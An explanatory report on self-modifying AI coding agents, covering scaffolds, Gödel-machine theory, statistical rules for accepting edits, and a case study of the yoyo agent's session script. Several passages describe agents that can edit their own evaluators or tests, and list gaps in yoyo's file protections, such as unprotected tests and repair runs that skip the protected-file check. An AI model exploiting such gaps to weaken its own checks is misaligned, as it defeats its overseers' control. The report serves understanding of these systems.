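# AI coding agents that read and rewrite their own source code, and how they are started from a single open-ended goal

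## What a coding agent can change when it edits its own source code

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to do software work. It reads files, runs commands, edits code and checks the results. An agent with access to its own source files can edit those too, and the edited version then does the agent's later work. Researchers call such systems self-improving, self-evolving or self-modifying agents. In a typical cycle, the agent reads its source code, chooses a change, writes it and runs a check. If the change passes, it becomes part of the agent. Some loops have a narrow target, such as a higher score on a set of programming problems, while others start from a few files and a broad statement of what the agent should become.

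Most research on self-modifying coding agents leaves the language model unchanged. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys 108 methods, of which 14 mainly update the model and the other 94 change the software around it.

### The model and the software around it

The base model is a large neural network that takes in text and produces a continuation. Its output depends on billions of numbers called weights, which are set during training and don't change in ordinary use. The model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and its context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take in at once. The model retains nothing between calls, so the text of each call must include everything that should affect the answer.

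A model needs tool calls to open a file or run a test. The surrounding software lists the available tools in the prompt, along with the format for requesting one. When the model's output contains a request in that format, the software carries it out, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again. This basic agent loop runs until the model gives a final answer or the software reaches a limit on time or cost.

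Very little code is enough for this. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, began their experiments with an agent that had a frozen model and two tools. One ran commands in Bash, a standard command-line shell, and the other viewed and edited directories and whole files. A single prompt gave the location of the code, the problem to solve and the project's testing framework. (The system's name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial.)

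Everything in such an agent apart from the model is the scaffold, which many engineers call the harness. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, write the whole agent as

A = (θ, Σ),

where θ stands for the weights and Σ for the scaffold. They break the scaffold down as Σ = (p, m, T, g): the prompts p, the memory m with its rules for storing and retrieving, the tools T, and the control logic g, which covers matters such as routing, scheduling and safety limits. The agent also has a working state X while it runs, made up of the conversation so far, its current plan and other short-term material. X strongly affects what the agent does next, but the software usually discards it when the task ends, so Ren and colleagues leave it out of A.

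The probability of any action depends on θ, Σ and X together, so an agent can behave quite differently with the same weights. A new scaffold may give the model different text, offer it different actions, or translate its output into actions differently. The loops described here change behavior this way, by replacing Σ while keeping θ fixed. The base model still limits what they can achieve, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge about their own system.

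### The editable parts

Prompts are the easiest part to change, since they are plain text. SePO, one of the methods in the survey by Zhou and colleagues, stores candidate system prompts (the standing instructions at the start of every task) and revises them based on evaluation scores. It also revises the instructions of the agent that writes the prompts.

Memory is what the agent has stored from earlier work. SWE-Exp, for instance, condenses successful and failed bug repairs into a bank of lessons for later repairs.

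An edit to a tool changes which operations the model can request. The first agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine could only view or replace an entire file. The loop later produced versions whose edit tool could show a chosen range of lines and replace a particular string, so the model could fix one line in a long file without writing out the whole file again.

Control flow is the code that determines the order of steps, how often the agent retries and when it stops. One edit in the same experiment made the agent attempt a task several times and had another model pick the best attempt. Zhou and colleagues describe a smaller change in a system called AHE. Once an output file passes validation, the scaffold records its path and intercepts any later command that would delete or reset the file.

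Tests and other evaluators are code too, so an agent with access to them can change the standard its own work must meet. The method in *Who Grades the Grader?* revises its evaluation functions alongside a library of skills, using a set of reference judgments to constrain the evaluator. When the researchers removed those references, the evaluator could end up passing everything, even while scores on the downstream tasks looked satisfactory. If the score rises after the agent and the evaluator have both changed, either change could be the cause, and only rerunning the old and new agents with the same evaluator can separate the two effects.

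The last part an agent can edit is the improvement procedure, which is the code that proposes changes and selects among them. STOP starts with a small program that uses a language model to improve other programs, then applies that program to itself. HyperAgents puts the agent that does the tasks and the agent that modifies it in one editable program, so a single edit can change either one.

Few systems open all of this to the agent. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the code that stores earlier versions and chooses which one to develop next stays fixed. *Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev et al., 2026) describes an agent of the same name whose editable repository contains its task loop, tools, prompts, memory code, review logic and user interfaces. A separate launcher handles startup, supervision and the emergency stop. The agent's owner selects one of three modes. The first blocks all edits to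 the agent's own repository, the second allows ordinary edits but protects the files that govern the agent, and the third allows edits to those files too, subject to review.

### Retrying, taking notes, editing the scaffold and retraining

Reports of agents that "learn" or "improve themselves" often run together four different things. Suppose an agent damages a long file because its edit tool can only replace whole files. It, or the people running it, could respond in any of these ways:

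| Response | What changes | What the next task inherits |
|---|---|---|
| Try the edit again, more carefully | The current attempt (X) | Nothing |
| Save a note: use a shell command to change long files | Stored memory (m, part of Σ) | The note, if the agent loads it and follows it |
| Add string replacement to the edit tool | Scaffold code (T, part of Σ) | The new operation, in every later run |
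| Train the model further on records of successful edits | The weights (θ) | A different model |

Zhou and colleagues count a change as self-evolution only if it goes beyond the current solution and persistently alters how the agent solves later tasks. A clever retry that leaves the agent unchanged does not qualify. Their definition has four criteria. The change must affect an identifiable component of the agent. The system must generate it from its own coding experience, such as test results or execution records. The agent must retain the change and use it in later work. That use must make the agent more capable, reliable or efficient, as shown by a comparison with the earlier version under similar conditions.

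The first criterion excludes much impressive work, including AlphaEvolve's search for better algorithms, which improves the programs it was asked to write, not the agent writing them. The survey applies the third criterion more loosely, accepting reuse within one long task. Live-SWE-agent meets it by building small utilities while it works on a bug and calling them mainly in later steps on the same bug. This is weaker evidence of lasting change than a tool the agent keeps for its next project.

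The fourth criterion is the hardest to meet. CTIM-Rover added memories of past tasks to an existing repair agent, and it did no better than the original agent in the configurations tested. Its developers suspected that irrelevant memories were distracting the model. Many agents make lasting changes to themselves that no one has shown to help, so the term "self-modification" is used here without assuming improvement. It means any lasting change that an agent makes to its own scaffold, provided the changed scaffold then runs the agent's later work.

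Notes and code edits both fall inside Σ, and the boundary between them is not sharp. Ren and colleagues use "skill" to mean an update that the agent keeps under a name and reuses, which can be an instruction, a memory entry or a working tool. In practice, though, a written lesson has an effect only when the agent retrieves it and the model acts on it, while a check in the control flow runs every time execution reaches that line. Code therefore applies rules more reliably, including bad ones. A check that triggers in the wrong circumstances will keep doing so until someone removes it.

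Retraining is further removed from an agent editing its own code, because a separate learning procedure adjusts the weights using examples or scores from the agent's work. Ren and colleagues describe scaffold changes as typically faster and easier to reverse than retraining. Zhang and colleagues imagine agents that rewrite their own training scripts, but they did not attempt it, citing the computation and complexity involved. AI companies also use AI to build their next models, a larger loop that includes people, training runs and hardware.

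### How a new session recovers its past

An agent that modifies itself over days or months cannot do so in one continuous conversation, because the context window fills up, the process stops, or an edit requires a restart before the new code can run. Some loops, including that of the self-editing coding agent yoyo, start each session with an empty context window by design. The new session has the same weights as the last one and whatever scaffold the last one left, but no record of the conversation that produced that scaffold. If the previous session found that an idea does not work but did not write this down, the new one may well try it again.

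Continuity therefore has to come from files. Ouroboros, by Razzhigaev and colleagues, keeps a constitution (its governing principles), an identity profile that the agent can edit, a scratchpad, a chronicle, project notes, records of past reviews and the Git history. The scaffold loads some of this into the prompt, and the agent can look up more.

One of their tests gives an idea of how useful such files can be. On CL-Bench, a benchmark of learning across an ordered series of tasks, they switched off code changes and cleared the conversation after every question, leaving only the agent's stored memory. The agent earned a normalized reward of 0.2301. The strongest baseline from the benchmark's developers, which kept the interaction history in the prompt, earned 0.1960 with the same model. The two systems also differ in other ways, so the gap does not measure the effect of memory alone. Still,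 the result suggests that an agent can perform well using what it wrote down, even when its conversation is cleared after each question.

Git, the version-control program that most software projects use, stores the rest of the record. A commit saves a snapshot of the project's files together with a message, a date and a link to the commit before it. By following those links, a new session can list every change in order and see which lines each one added or removed. The reasons for a change appear only if an earlier session wrote them in the message or in a file.

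Reverting a commit creates a new commit that undoes the old one's changes. The mistake and its removal both stay in the history, where a later session can find them. Reverting is important for an agent that edits its own code, because a bad edit can break the tools the agent needs to repair it. If that happens, something outside the edited code has to detect the failure and restore a working version. Reverting restores only files in the repository. It doesn't undo messages the agent has sent or money it has spent, or remove what the faulty version wrote in notes kept elsewhere.

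A commit can also serve as a gate that a change must pass before it becomes part of the running agent. In Ouroboros, the software first runs automatic checks on the exact line changes awaiting commit and computes a fingerprint of them. Reviewers then examine the changes, and the software checks the fingerprint again before it commits. Any edit made after the first fingerprint invalidates the review, so the agent cannot get approval for one version and commit another. An accepted commit becomes the code that runs later tasks. If the change is rejected, the agent continues with its existing code.

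### The benchmarks

Most experiments judge a new version of an agent by running it on a standard set of programming tasks. Four sets come up repeatedly.

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from open-source Python projects, each requiring a code change that resolves a real reported issue and passes tests the agent cannot see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons why the company stopped reporting scores on it. Reviewers examined 138 problems that one of its models did not consistently solve, and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them, including many tests that reject correct solutions. Every leading model OpenAI tested could also reproduce the original fix or specific details of the problem text for some tasks, which means those tasks were in its training data. Memorization has less effect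 on comparisons between two scaffolds on the same model, since both have access to whatever the model memorized, but the faulty tests still affect these comparisons.

SWE-bench Pro has longer tasks that involve several files, and its public portion contains 731 of them. OpenAI at first recommended it as the replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in a later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

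Polyglot covers several programming languages, including C++, Rust and Python, and most of its tasks require writing a solution from scratch in a single file.

Terminal-Bench, in version 2.1, consists of 89 difficult tasks that an agent carries out through a command-line terminal.

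## What theory says about proving or measuring a self-improvement

A self-modifying agent needs a rule for deciding whether an edited version is better than the current one. The strictest rule, proposed by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, requires a mathematical proof. Current coding agents instead run the edited version on sample tasks, so the result depends partly on chance. Several recent papers examine how much testing a self-improvement loop needs before its decisions become reliable.

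### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) gives the full design of the theoretical program that the Darwin Gödel Machine is named after. The program is itself named after Kurt Gödel, the logician who showed how formal statements can refer to themselves.

The initial program has two parts. One deals with the environment and can be any existing learning method. The other, the proof searcher, looks for improvements as measured by a utility function that the designer supplies. Schmidhuber's main example is the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life:

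u(s, Env) = E[ r(now) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here, s is the machine's complete internal state, including its code, Env is the state of the environment, r is the reward at each time step, and T is the last step. Time spent searching lowers u if the machine could have earned reward in that time.

The searcher starts from axioms, which are statements assumed to be true. They describe how each hardware instruction changes the state, which events bring reward, what the designer knows about the environment (possibly only probabilities), the utility function and the initial program itself. The axioms can describe the program that contains them without circularity, since a program can print its own source code.

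The search runs through small programs that write proofs. Each gets a share of the running time in proportion to a probability assigned in advance, and the total allowance doubles from one phase to the next. These programs can extend a proof only through a few fixed instructions, such as adding an axiom or applying a rule of inference, so an invalid step cannot get in. They also write a candidate replacement program, called switchprog. A further instruction, check(), looks at the last line of the proof. The switch goes ahead if that line has the form

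u(switch to switchprog at time t₁) > u(do not switch at time t₁)

and t₁ has not yet passed. The machine then waits for t₁ and hands control to switchprog, which may overwrite everything, including the proof searcher.

The right-hand side of the inequality, the utility of not switching, includes the chance that the machine will find a better rewrite if it keeps searching. A proof of the inequality therefore shows that switching now has higher expected utility than waiting for any alternative the searcher would produce, which makes this more than a greedy search. Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite globally optimal. It is optimal relative to the utility function, the axioms and the initial search strategy, and the theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent. A better program than switchprog may still exist, and a proof from false axioms about the environment guarantees nothing about the real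 environment.

Since u counts all future reward, the proof also covers how the rewrite affects later rewrites. In a short restatement, *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (2007), Schmidhuber notes that even a rewrite that destroys the proof searcher can be optimal. For example, if reward comes only from pressing a lever as fast as possible forever, running the search code wastes time.

The machine skips every good change that it cannot prove is good. Gödel's results imply that some true statements cannot be proved in the machine's formal system, and limits on time and memory keep it from proving many more.

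### Why a coding agent cannot supply the proof

In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue that proving a self-improvement is hard because it requires an adequate formal model of a complex learning system and then a proof about changes to it, both of which are difficult to obtain. Randomness does not prevent such proofs, because axioms can include probabilities.

Suppose an agent is considering adding one sentence to its system prompt. To prove that this raises expected reward, it would need premises about how the base model's output will change and what tasks people will bring. The model is a computable function, so its billions of weights could in principle serve as axioms, but an agent that reaches the model through a company's interface has no access to them. Nobody knows a general law that connects the wording of a prompt to the share of bugs a model fixes,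 and a stronger theorem prover would not supply the missing premises. In practice, the agent has to run the model to find out whether the new sentence helps.

A few edits can be proven to be improvements. If a new file parser always gives the same output as the old one in half the time, the agent can prove that without reasoning about the model. But most edits of interest change what the model reads or what it can do, so systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine still rewrite themselves but use benchmark scores instead of proofs.

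### How much a test score can show

Suppose an agent truly solves 50% of tasks of a certain kind, and its developers test it on 60 of them, chosen at random. The standard error of the score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 60) ≈ 0.065,

or 6.5 percentage points. Roughly one test in three will miss the true rate by more than that.

Choosing among versions makes the error worse. Suppose an agent solves 50% of tasks, and a loop produces seven versions of it whose edits have no effect, tests each on 60 tasks and keeps the one with the highest score. The highest of seven independent, normally distributed scores is on average 1.35 standard errors above the mean, or about 9 points here, so the winner scores about 59% on average although its true success rate is still 50%. If all seven attempt the same 60 tasks, the overestimate is smaller, because luck in the choice of tasks affects them equally and only variation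 between runs separates them. Retesting the winner on new tasks removes the bias.

Real but modest gains are hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 55%, with a 5% false-alarm rate, each version needs

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.05² ≈ 1,560 tasks,

if the two samples are independent. SWE-bench Verified, with its 500 tasks, is less than a third of that size.

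Running both versions on the same tasks helps, since only the tasks that one solves and the other fails help measure the difference between them. If the new version solves 10% of tasks that the old one fails, and fails 5% that the old one solves, about 470 tasks are enough to detect the difference. SWE-bench Verified has enough tasks for one such comparison, but a self-modifying loop makes dozens, often on the same tasks that suggested the edits. Zhou and colleagues warn that using related tasks to build updates, select candidates and report results can make adaptation to the evaluator look like general progress.

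### Acceptance rules for many cycles

The simplest correction raises the bar according to the number of comparisons. Wei, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agent Harness*, consider a loop with T rounds and at most K candidates per round. In each round, the loop fixes its candidates and then draws m new tasks to test them. It accepts a candidate only if its lead over the current version exceeds

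√(2 ln(KT/δ) / m).

With probability at least 1 − δ, every accepted candidate is then a true improvement on the mixture of tasks the loop has been given so far. With 60 tasks, 100 comparisons in total and δ = 5%, the required lead is 50 points. Reducing that lead to 5 points takes about 6,100 new tasks per round, or about 61,000 over ten rounds.

That rule needs a limit on the number of comparisons, which an open-ended loop may not have. Wu and colleagues instead give the loop a lifetime error budget δ and use part of it on each test. One schedule allots δ/(k(k+1)) to test number k, so a 5% budget gives 2.5% to the first test, 0.83% to the second and smaller amounts after that, with a total that never exceeds 5%. They prove that the probability of the loop ever accepting a change that is not an improvement is at most δ. The loop must fix each candidate before drawing the data used to test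 it, and each test must be valid given everything that came before. Failed and interrupted tests also count against the budget. If the utility function also stays the same, then with probability at least 1 − δ the agent never gets worse by that measure.

This safety requires many paired results. By their sample-size formula, a test at a 5% error level that has an 80% chance of accepting a true 5-point gain needs about 7,200. At the error level the schedule allows for the tenth test, it needs about 13,000. These figures are far above 470 because the formula makes no assumption about how rarely the two versions disagree, so a sharper test could work with fewer results.

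Wu and colleagues tried the method on a small numerical problem, in which a program adjusts the settings of an integration routine and the true value of every setting is known. A rule that accepted any change with a positive result on eight task pairs accepted at least one non-improving change in 76.5% of 2,000 runs. The budgeted rule accepted none, and its final success rate was slightly higher (77.7% against 75.8%), but it used 8.9 times as many evaluations. Testing each change at a flat 5% level, with no lifetime budget, also produced no errors and used fewer evaluations than the budgeted rule. In this experiment, the benefit came from the confirmation test, and the budget had no visible additional benefit.

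An average gain can conceal losses on tasks the agent used to solve. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, address this by measuring the two groups separately. Let Z be the agent's current failure rate, L the contribution to the overall score from tasks it now fails, and D the average size of the change, up or down, on tasks it now solves. The overall gain is then at least

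L − (1 − Z) × D.

For an agent that fails half its tasks, an edit with D = 4 points is sure to help on balance if L exceeds 2 points. The acceptance rule estimates these quantities from validation tasks, allows for sampling error and adopts the edit only if the lower bound on the gain is positive. With high probability, the guaranteed gains add up over successive edits. However, the rule can improve the agent only up to a ceiling, because as the agent nears a perfect score, the remaining gains become too small to outweigh the losses that the rule allows for. A rule that uses each candidate's measured losses can go beyond this ceiling, but checking still takes more work as the possible gains shrink.

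Strict rules also reject many good edits. Cai and colleagues had a model generate 288 scaffold edits for DS-1000, a set of data-science coding problems, and validated them on 48 tasks in each of four settings. Only two of the 288 passed validation, although between 26% and 39% met the target for improvement on separate audit tasks, depending on how the model had generated them. One rejected edit had an estimated L of 14.6 points on the validation tasks, but the lower confidence bound was 3.8, below the required 5. Additional runs on the audit tasks supported an overall gain of at least 5.6 points for that edit.

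Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, study a different danger, that self-modification keeps widening the range of programs the agent could become. They treat the agent as a learner that chooses a predictor from a family and can also edit the family. The learner has a guarantee if, for any distribution of data, a finite number of examples is enough to find a predictor close to the best in the family. They prove that this guarantee survives self-modification if and only if the union of all families the agent can reach has limited capacity, meaning that there is a limit to how many inputs it can label in every possible combination.

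Their example is a learner that separates points with polynomials and may raise the degree whenever its measure of success improves. Each added degree fits the existing data at least as well as before, so a rule that rewards fit can keep approving increases. Without a cap on the degree, no fixed amount of data is enough for every case. Their remedy is to accept an edit only if validation error falls by a set margin and the new model family stays inside a capped collection chosen in advance. The loop can then reuse the same validation tasks, because the margin covers every member of the collection at once.

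For a coding agent, a useful cap is hard to find. Limiting file size gives a finite cap, since a 10-kilobyte scaffold contains 80,000 bits and so has at most 2^80,000 variants. But by the standard bound for a finite collection, estimating all their success rates to within 5 percentage points would take about 11 million tasks. Wang and colleagues say that designing practical capacity measures is an open problem. Their acceptance theorem also assumes that the learner finds the best-fitting predictor in each family, which a language model proposing edits does not do.

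### Where working loops depart from the assumptions

Most of these rules require new, independent tasks for each decision, but a benchmark has a fixed number of tasks. Wei and colleagues point out that two published systems, HarnessBank and Self-Harness, reuse tasks during their search, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them. Hiding the tasks from the agent doesn't fix this, because each decision to accept or reject an edit still carries information about the tasks into later edits.

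The agent must also be unable to modify the evaluator, and some loops meet this condition. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) describes a loop whose safeguards are all in parts the agent cannot modify, including the check on which files an edit touches and a scan for attempts to cheat the evaluation. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) describes a loop that allows changes to the local evaluator when its results differ from the real-world evaluator's. Such a change may well correct the local evaluator, but a guarantee made under the old version does not apply to the new one.

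Testing an edit is harder when the agent's own edits affect the tasks it will face. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, proposes a test that stays valid however often the loop checks the results, and that subtracts an allowance for the shift the edit causes. The statistical parts have published proofs, but Sengupta says it is an open question whether they remain safe together in a loop that generates its own candidates and data. The test may also keep rejecting edits forever.

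Sengupta left this test out of the live coding runs because it took too long. In those runs, which relied on other parts of the system, the number of SWE-bench Verified problems solved rose from 24 to 28 out of 52 with one model and from 29 to 34 with another. For two independent scores on 52 tasks, the standard error of the difference is about five tasks. Testing both versions on the same tasks reduces that error, but single runs cannot show whether the gains are real.

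### What the task sample leaves out

Even if a loop met every assumption, the guarantee would cover only its average score on the kind of tasks it sampled. Wu and colleagues state that their result does not limit catastrophic losses in rare cases. If an edited agent deletes no user files in 60 test tasks, it could still delete them in as many as 5% of tasks (at 95% confidence). An evaluator that only runs unit tests will not detect a deleted file outside the project, a leaked password or code that nobody can maintain, however many tasks the loop uses. Wei and colleagues allow for a known gap between the evaluator and the real goal by raising the required lead. If each version's score may be off by up to 3 points, the required lead rises by 6 points. Someone has to establish the size of that gap by other means, such as independent human assessment.

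The score also leaves out the agent's ability to improve further. Cai and colleagues construct a case in which an edit truly raises performance but leaves the agent unable to ever produce another qualifying edit. Schmidhuber's inequality would include that loss, because it compares the whole future after switching with the whole future without switching. A benchmark comparison measures only how well the two versions do the tasks now. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a later coding system, tries to account for part of an edit's future effect by judging a version on the performance of its descendants.

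## How published loops start from one goal and run a session

The open-source coding agent yoyo has been modifying itself for months. Its creator, who posts as liyuanhao and publishes the project on GitHub as yologdev, started it on 28 February 2026 with about 200 lines of code and one goal. The agent keeps an edit if the program compiles, the tests pass and a short review by the model does not reject it. It does not compare the success rates of its old and new versions. The seed prompt, the script that runs each session and the agent's journal are public, so anyone can trace how the goal led to particular edits.

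### The seed agent and its goal

The first version came from yologdev's *yoagent*, a Rust framework for building agents. One of its examples is a small command-line coding agent that can run shell commands, search text, and list, read, write and edit files. The agent runs the basic agent loop, with no planning or reflection steps.

The seed prompt, yologdev's *Who I Am*, is a page of first-person text in the file IDENTITY.md. The goal is to "evolve myself into an open-source coding agent that rivals Claude Code", Anthropic's commercial coding agent. The measure of success is the question "could a real developer choose me over Claude Code for real work?" The agent may modify only its own source code and should pick one thing to improve each session.

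Eight rules follow. The agent should do one thing at a time, and every change must compile and pass the tests. It should write an honest journal entry every session and never delete the journal. It should write tests before adding features and give reasons for its changes. It should value users' reports above its own guesses, and it may use the internet to learn.

The prompt also lists the agent's resources: its source code, a shell, internet access, a GitHub account, a folder of lessons and the journal. A model that starts with an empty context window would otherwise have to search for these.

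A second file, yoyo-agent's *Personality*, contains an instruction to write as a small octopus that is curious and a little stubborn and admits when it is stuck. The journal's many expressions of embarrassment and wonder follow this instruction, so they are weak evidence of anything else about the agent.

The ambition affects planning, when the model reads it and looks for features that Claude Code has and yoyo lacks. No part of the loop, including the gate for each edit, measures whether a developer would choose yoyo.

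### One session, step by step

A shell script runs each session. In the spring 2026 version of yologdev's *scripts/evolve.sh*, a timer starts the script every hour, and the script exits unless eight hours have passed since the last scheduled session. (By late August, the session tags listed with yologdev's *yoyo-evolve v0.1.15* were about three hours apart.)

The script first compiles the current version and runs its tests. If either step fails, the session ends. It then looks up the result of the last automatic checks on GitHub, which run after each upload and treat style warnings as errors. If those checks failed, the script adds the last 30 lines of the log to the planning prompt as the first thing to fix.

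Next, the script collects up to 15 public issues, which are bug reports and requests that anyone can file on GitHub. It adds up to five issues that the agent filed as its own backlog and up to five in which it asked people for help. Anyone could hide instructions to the agent in an issue, so the planning prompt includes a warning to treat this text as untrusted.

The rest of the session consists of separate runs of the agent, each with an empty context window:

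| Run | Time limit | Main input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment | 10 minutes | Source code, recent journal entries and commits, lessons, competitors' websites | A report of up to about three pages |
| Planning | 10 minutes | The assessment, failed checks and issues | One file per task |
| Implementation, for each task | 15 minutes | One task file | A commit |
| Evaluation, for each task | 3 minutes | The task and the changed lines | PASS or FAIL, with a reason |
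| Journal, if no entry exists yet | 2 minutes | Earlier entries and this session's commits | Two to four sentences |
| Reflection | 2 minutes | The journal and this session's commits | At most one lesson |
| Replies | 3 minutes | Issues and this session's commits | Comments on GitHub |

During assessment, the agent also builds and tests its own program and tries it with a simple prompt. The planning run then works from the resulting report and is told not to open the source code. Its prompt ranks failed checks first, followed by the largest gap with Claude Code, bugs the agent found in itself and friction for users. Community issues come near the bottom, below the agent's own backlog, even though IDENTITY.md ranks users' reports above the agent's guesses. If planning produces no tasks, the script supplies one, which is to find and make "the most impactful improvement you can make".

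The script carries out at most five tasks per session, although the seed prompt specifies one improvement. For each task, the agent writes a test first where possible, makes the change, and runs the formatter, style checker, build and tests before committing. If the run is interrupted after a commit, a second run receives the list of commits, the unfinished changes and the state of the build, and continues from there.

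The script then runs its own checks. It rejects the task if the agent changed a protected file, and it compiles the program and runs the tests again. If they pass, the evaluation run compares the changed lines with the task description and may try the new feature. It is instructed to fail the task only for clear faults, such as a feature that does not work or a new security problem. The script rejects the task if the verdict is FAIL, but accepts it if the evaluation times out or produces no verdict.

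After a rejection, the script resets the repository to the commit before the task. Unlike a Git revert, this removes the rejected commits from the history before they are pushed. The script also adds an issue to the backlog for later sessions, with the task description and the reason for the rejection. The project's README, yologdev's *yoyo*, describes the Git log and the journal as the entire history, but neither preserves the rejected code.

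Once all tasks are done, the script checks the whole program again. If something is broken, the agent gets two five-minute runs to repair it. If those fail, the script restores the source files to their state at the start of the session. The journal, reflection and reply runs follow, and then the upload. GitHub's checks start only after the upload, so code that fails them stays in the public version until a later session fixes it.

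### Each accepted edit changes the next editor

All the runs share one compiled program, which the script builds at the start of the session. When the agent edits the source and compiles it, the new program replaces the old one on disk. A run already in progress keeps the old code, but the next run uses the new code, so the second task of a session can run on a scaffold that the first task changed.

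*My 200-line baby agent has one goal* (liyuanhao, 2026), a launch post from Day 4 of the agent yoyo, reports that an entire session failed because the model provider's servers were overloaded. On Day 47, yoyo changed its own retry code to wait longer and try more times when that happens. Every later session that edits yoyo depends on that code.

The script compiles the edited code just before the evaluation, so the edited version evaluates itself. If an edit passed the tests but made the program crash on startup, the evaluation would produce no verdict and the script would accept the edit. Later runs would crash too, including any meant to repair the damage. Because the script keeps no older copy of the program, someone would have to intervene.

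A rejected edit can also affect the next task. Resetting the repository restores the source files but not the compiled program, and the script does not rebuild the program before the next task. If the rejected code compiled, that task starts on the rejected version.

### How a new run knows about earlier ones

A session with five tasks involves about fifteen runs, and no run has access to another's conversation. Runs in the same session share information through the assessment, the task files and the commits. The journal, the Git log, the backlog and the lessons carry information from one session to the next.

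The agent adds a lesson to the archive only if it is new and would change the agent's future actions. The prompt's instructions are to record lessons about the agent's habits and decisions, and to leave out notes on the structure of the code. According to yologdev, a daily job condenses the archive into a shorter file, with recent lessons in full and older ones grouped by theme. The full archive stays on disk, and the script puts the shorter file into most of the session's prompts, along with the identity and personality texts.

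The public journal, yologdev's *$ yoyo --status*, describes seven sessions over Days 42 to 44 in which the agent committed working code that then disappeared. One of the agent's own tests ran a Git revert on the real repository, so each time the gate ran the tests, that test undid the commit the gate was checking.

The agent eventually traced the fault and removed the test. On Day 45 it also added a guard that stops any test from running destructive Git commands in the project folder. According to its journal, it did this because of a lesson it had written on Day 36, that fixing one instance of a bug creates false confidence about similar bugs.

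Memory helped less in finding the fault. Several entries described the same symptom in detail, but the sessions kept repeating the failure. Writing a plan in the journal also does not reliably make later runs carry it out. Entries from Day 2 onward repeatedly listed streaming output as the next job, but no session built the missing part until Day 8.

The journal also contains errors about its own history. According to a Day 10 entry, permission prompts had been next on the list for ten days, but the earliest entry about them dates from Day 5. Later runs read these entries as history, so they can inherit such errors. The script's fallback also adds an entry when the agent doesn't write one, as it did for two of the three sessions on Day 2.

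### What people still supply

According to the README, "No human writes its code" and the agent follows no roadmap. But a person has to set it up. In yologdev's *Grow Your Own Agent*, the instructions for starting a copy, the owner's tasks include writing the goal and the personality, choosing a model, supplying an access key, giving the agent permission to change the repository and switching on the schedule. The owner also pays for the model. The first four days cost about $12, according to liyuanhao, and the instructions put later sessions with Claude Opus at $3 to $8 each.

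A copy also inherits the session script, which contains the phase prompts, time limits, priority ranking and gate. According to yologdev's *Safety & Anti-Crash Guarantees*, only human maintainers may change this script, the identity and personality files, the settings for GitHub's checks and two supporting scripts. This rule is meant to stop the agent from weakening its own safety checks while trying to improve them. The session script also protects four skills, which are instruction files that the agent loads in each run. Ouroboros similarly keeps a launcher outside the code that the agent edits.

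"No human writes its code" fits how the loop works if it refers only to edits to the source folder after the first day. It is false of the whole system, because people maintain the code that controls when the agent runs, what it reads and which edits are kept. The second claim is also too strong. The agent chooses the individual features, but the planning prompt gives it a kind of roadmap by putting the largest gap with Claude Code near the top of every session's list.

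Users' votes also affect the priority of issues, and sponsors who pay at least $5 a month move ahead of other users. A one-time payment of $2 buys a sponsor with an open issue a session outside the normal schedule.

Human control of the loop has benefits, but it can also prevent the agent from fixing bugs. In the spring version, the script deletes the folder of planning files before the reply run can read the planned replies in it. The agent cannot fix this because the script is protected.

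The protection also has gaps. The list of protected files omits the tests, so the agent can edit them even though they are the main part of the gate. The agent is told never to delete existing tests, but the script doesn't enforce this. The list also omits the small script that loads the identity text and lessons, even though the protected session script runs it at the start of every session. The check for protected files covers only the implementation tasks, so the repair, journal and reflection runs can commit changes without it.

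By June 2026, the creator had added a second loop to yologdev's *yoyo* for revising skills, and a later version listed seven skills as immutable. The instructions for the new loop, *skill-evolve*, allow the agent to edit only skills it wrote and prohibit changes to the creator's skills and to the instructions themselves.

Before keeping a revision, the agent writes two or three test prompts, briefly predicts how the old and new versions would handle them, and compares the predictions. This is much weaker evidence than running the tasks. Each revision or new skill must also come with a forecast of what should change and by when, and a plan in case it does not. No program checks the forecasts, although a later run or a person can.

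### An agent rebuilt from a specification

yoyo's goal leaves the finished product undefined. Monperrus (2026), in *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*, began with a complete description of the desired agent. A language model wrote the description, which is 926 words long and covers the command-line interface, the handling of tools and errors, and the basic agent loop. Monperrus gave it to Claude Code, running the model Sonnet 4.6, with the instruction to implement it in a single Python file. The result worked without manual edits. Monperrus then gave the new agent the same description and the same instruction, and it produced another working agent.

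Let s be the specification, and let F(s, a) be the program that agent a writes when asked to implement s. Then

agent₀ = F(s, Claude Code)

agent₁ = F(s, agent₀).

The model for this experiment is the self-hosting compiler, which can translate its own source code into a program the machine can run. The developers of a new language write the first compiler in another language, then use that compiler to build one written in the new language. After that, they no longer need the first compiler.

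The second equation describes reproduction. Both agents aim at the same s, and success means that both satisfy it, which Monperrus checked by hand. *The Coding Agent Bootstrap*, a shorter version of the work, calls agent₁ "observationally equivalent" to agent₀ and says the sequence converges immediately. The procedure doesn't check whether later agents are better than earlier ones or select for improvement, so someone has to write a better s to get a better agent this way.

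The equivalence covers only what s describes. Two programs could satisfy its 926 words and still differ in cost, speed, or the share of SWE-bench Verified problems they solve. Compiler developers can often use a stricter test, because a deterministic compiler that rebuilds itself should eventually produce an identical file. But a language model usually writes somewhat different code each time.

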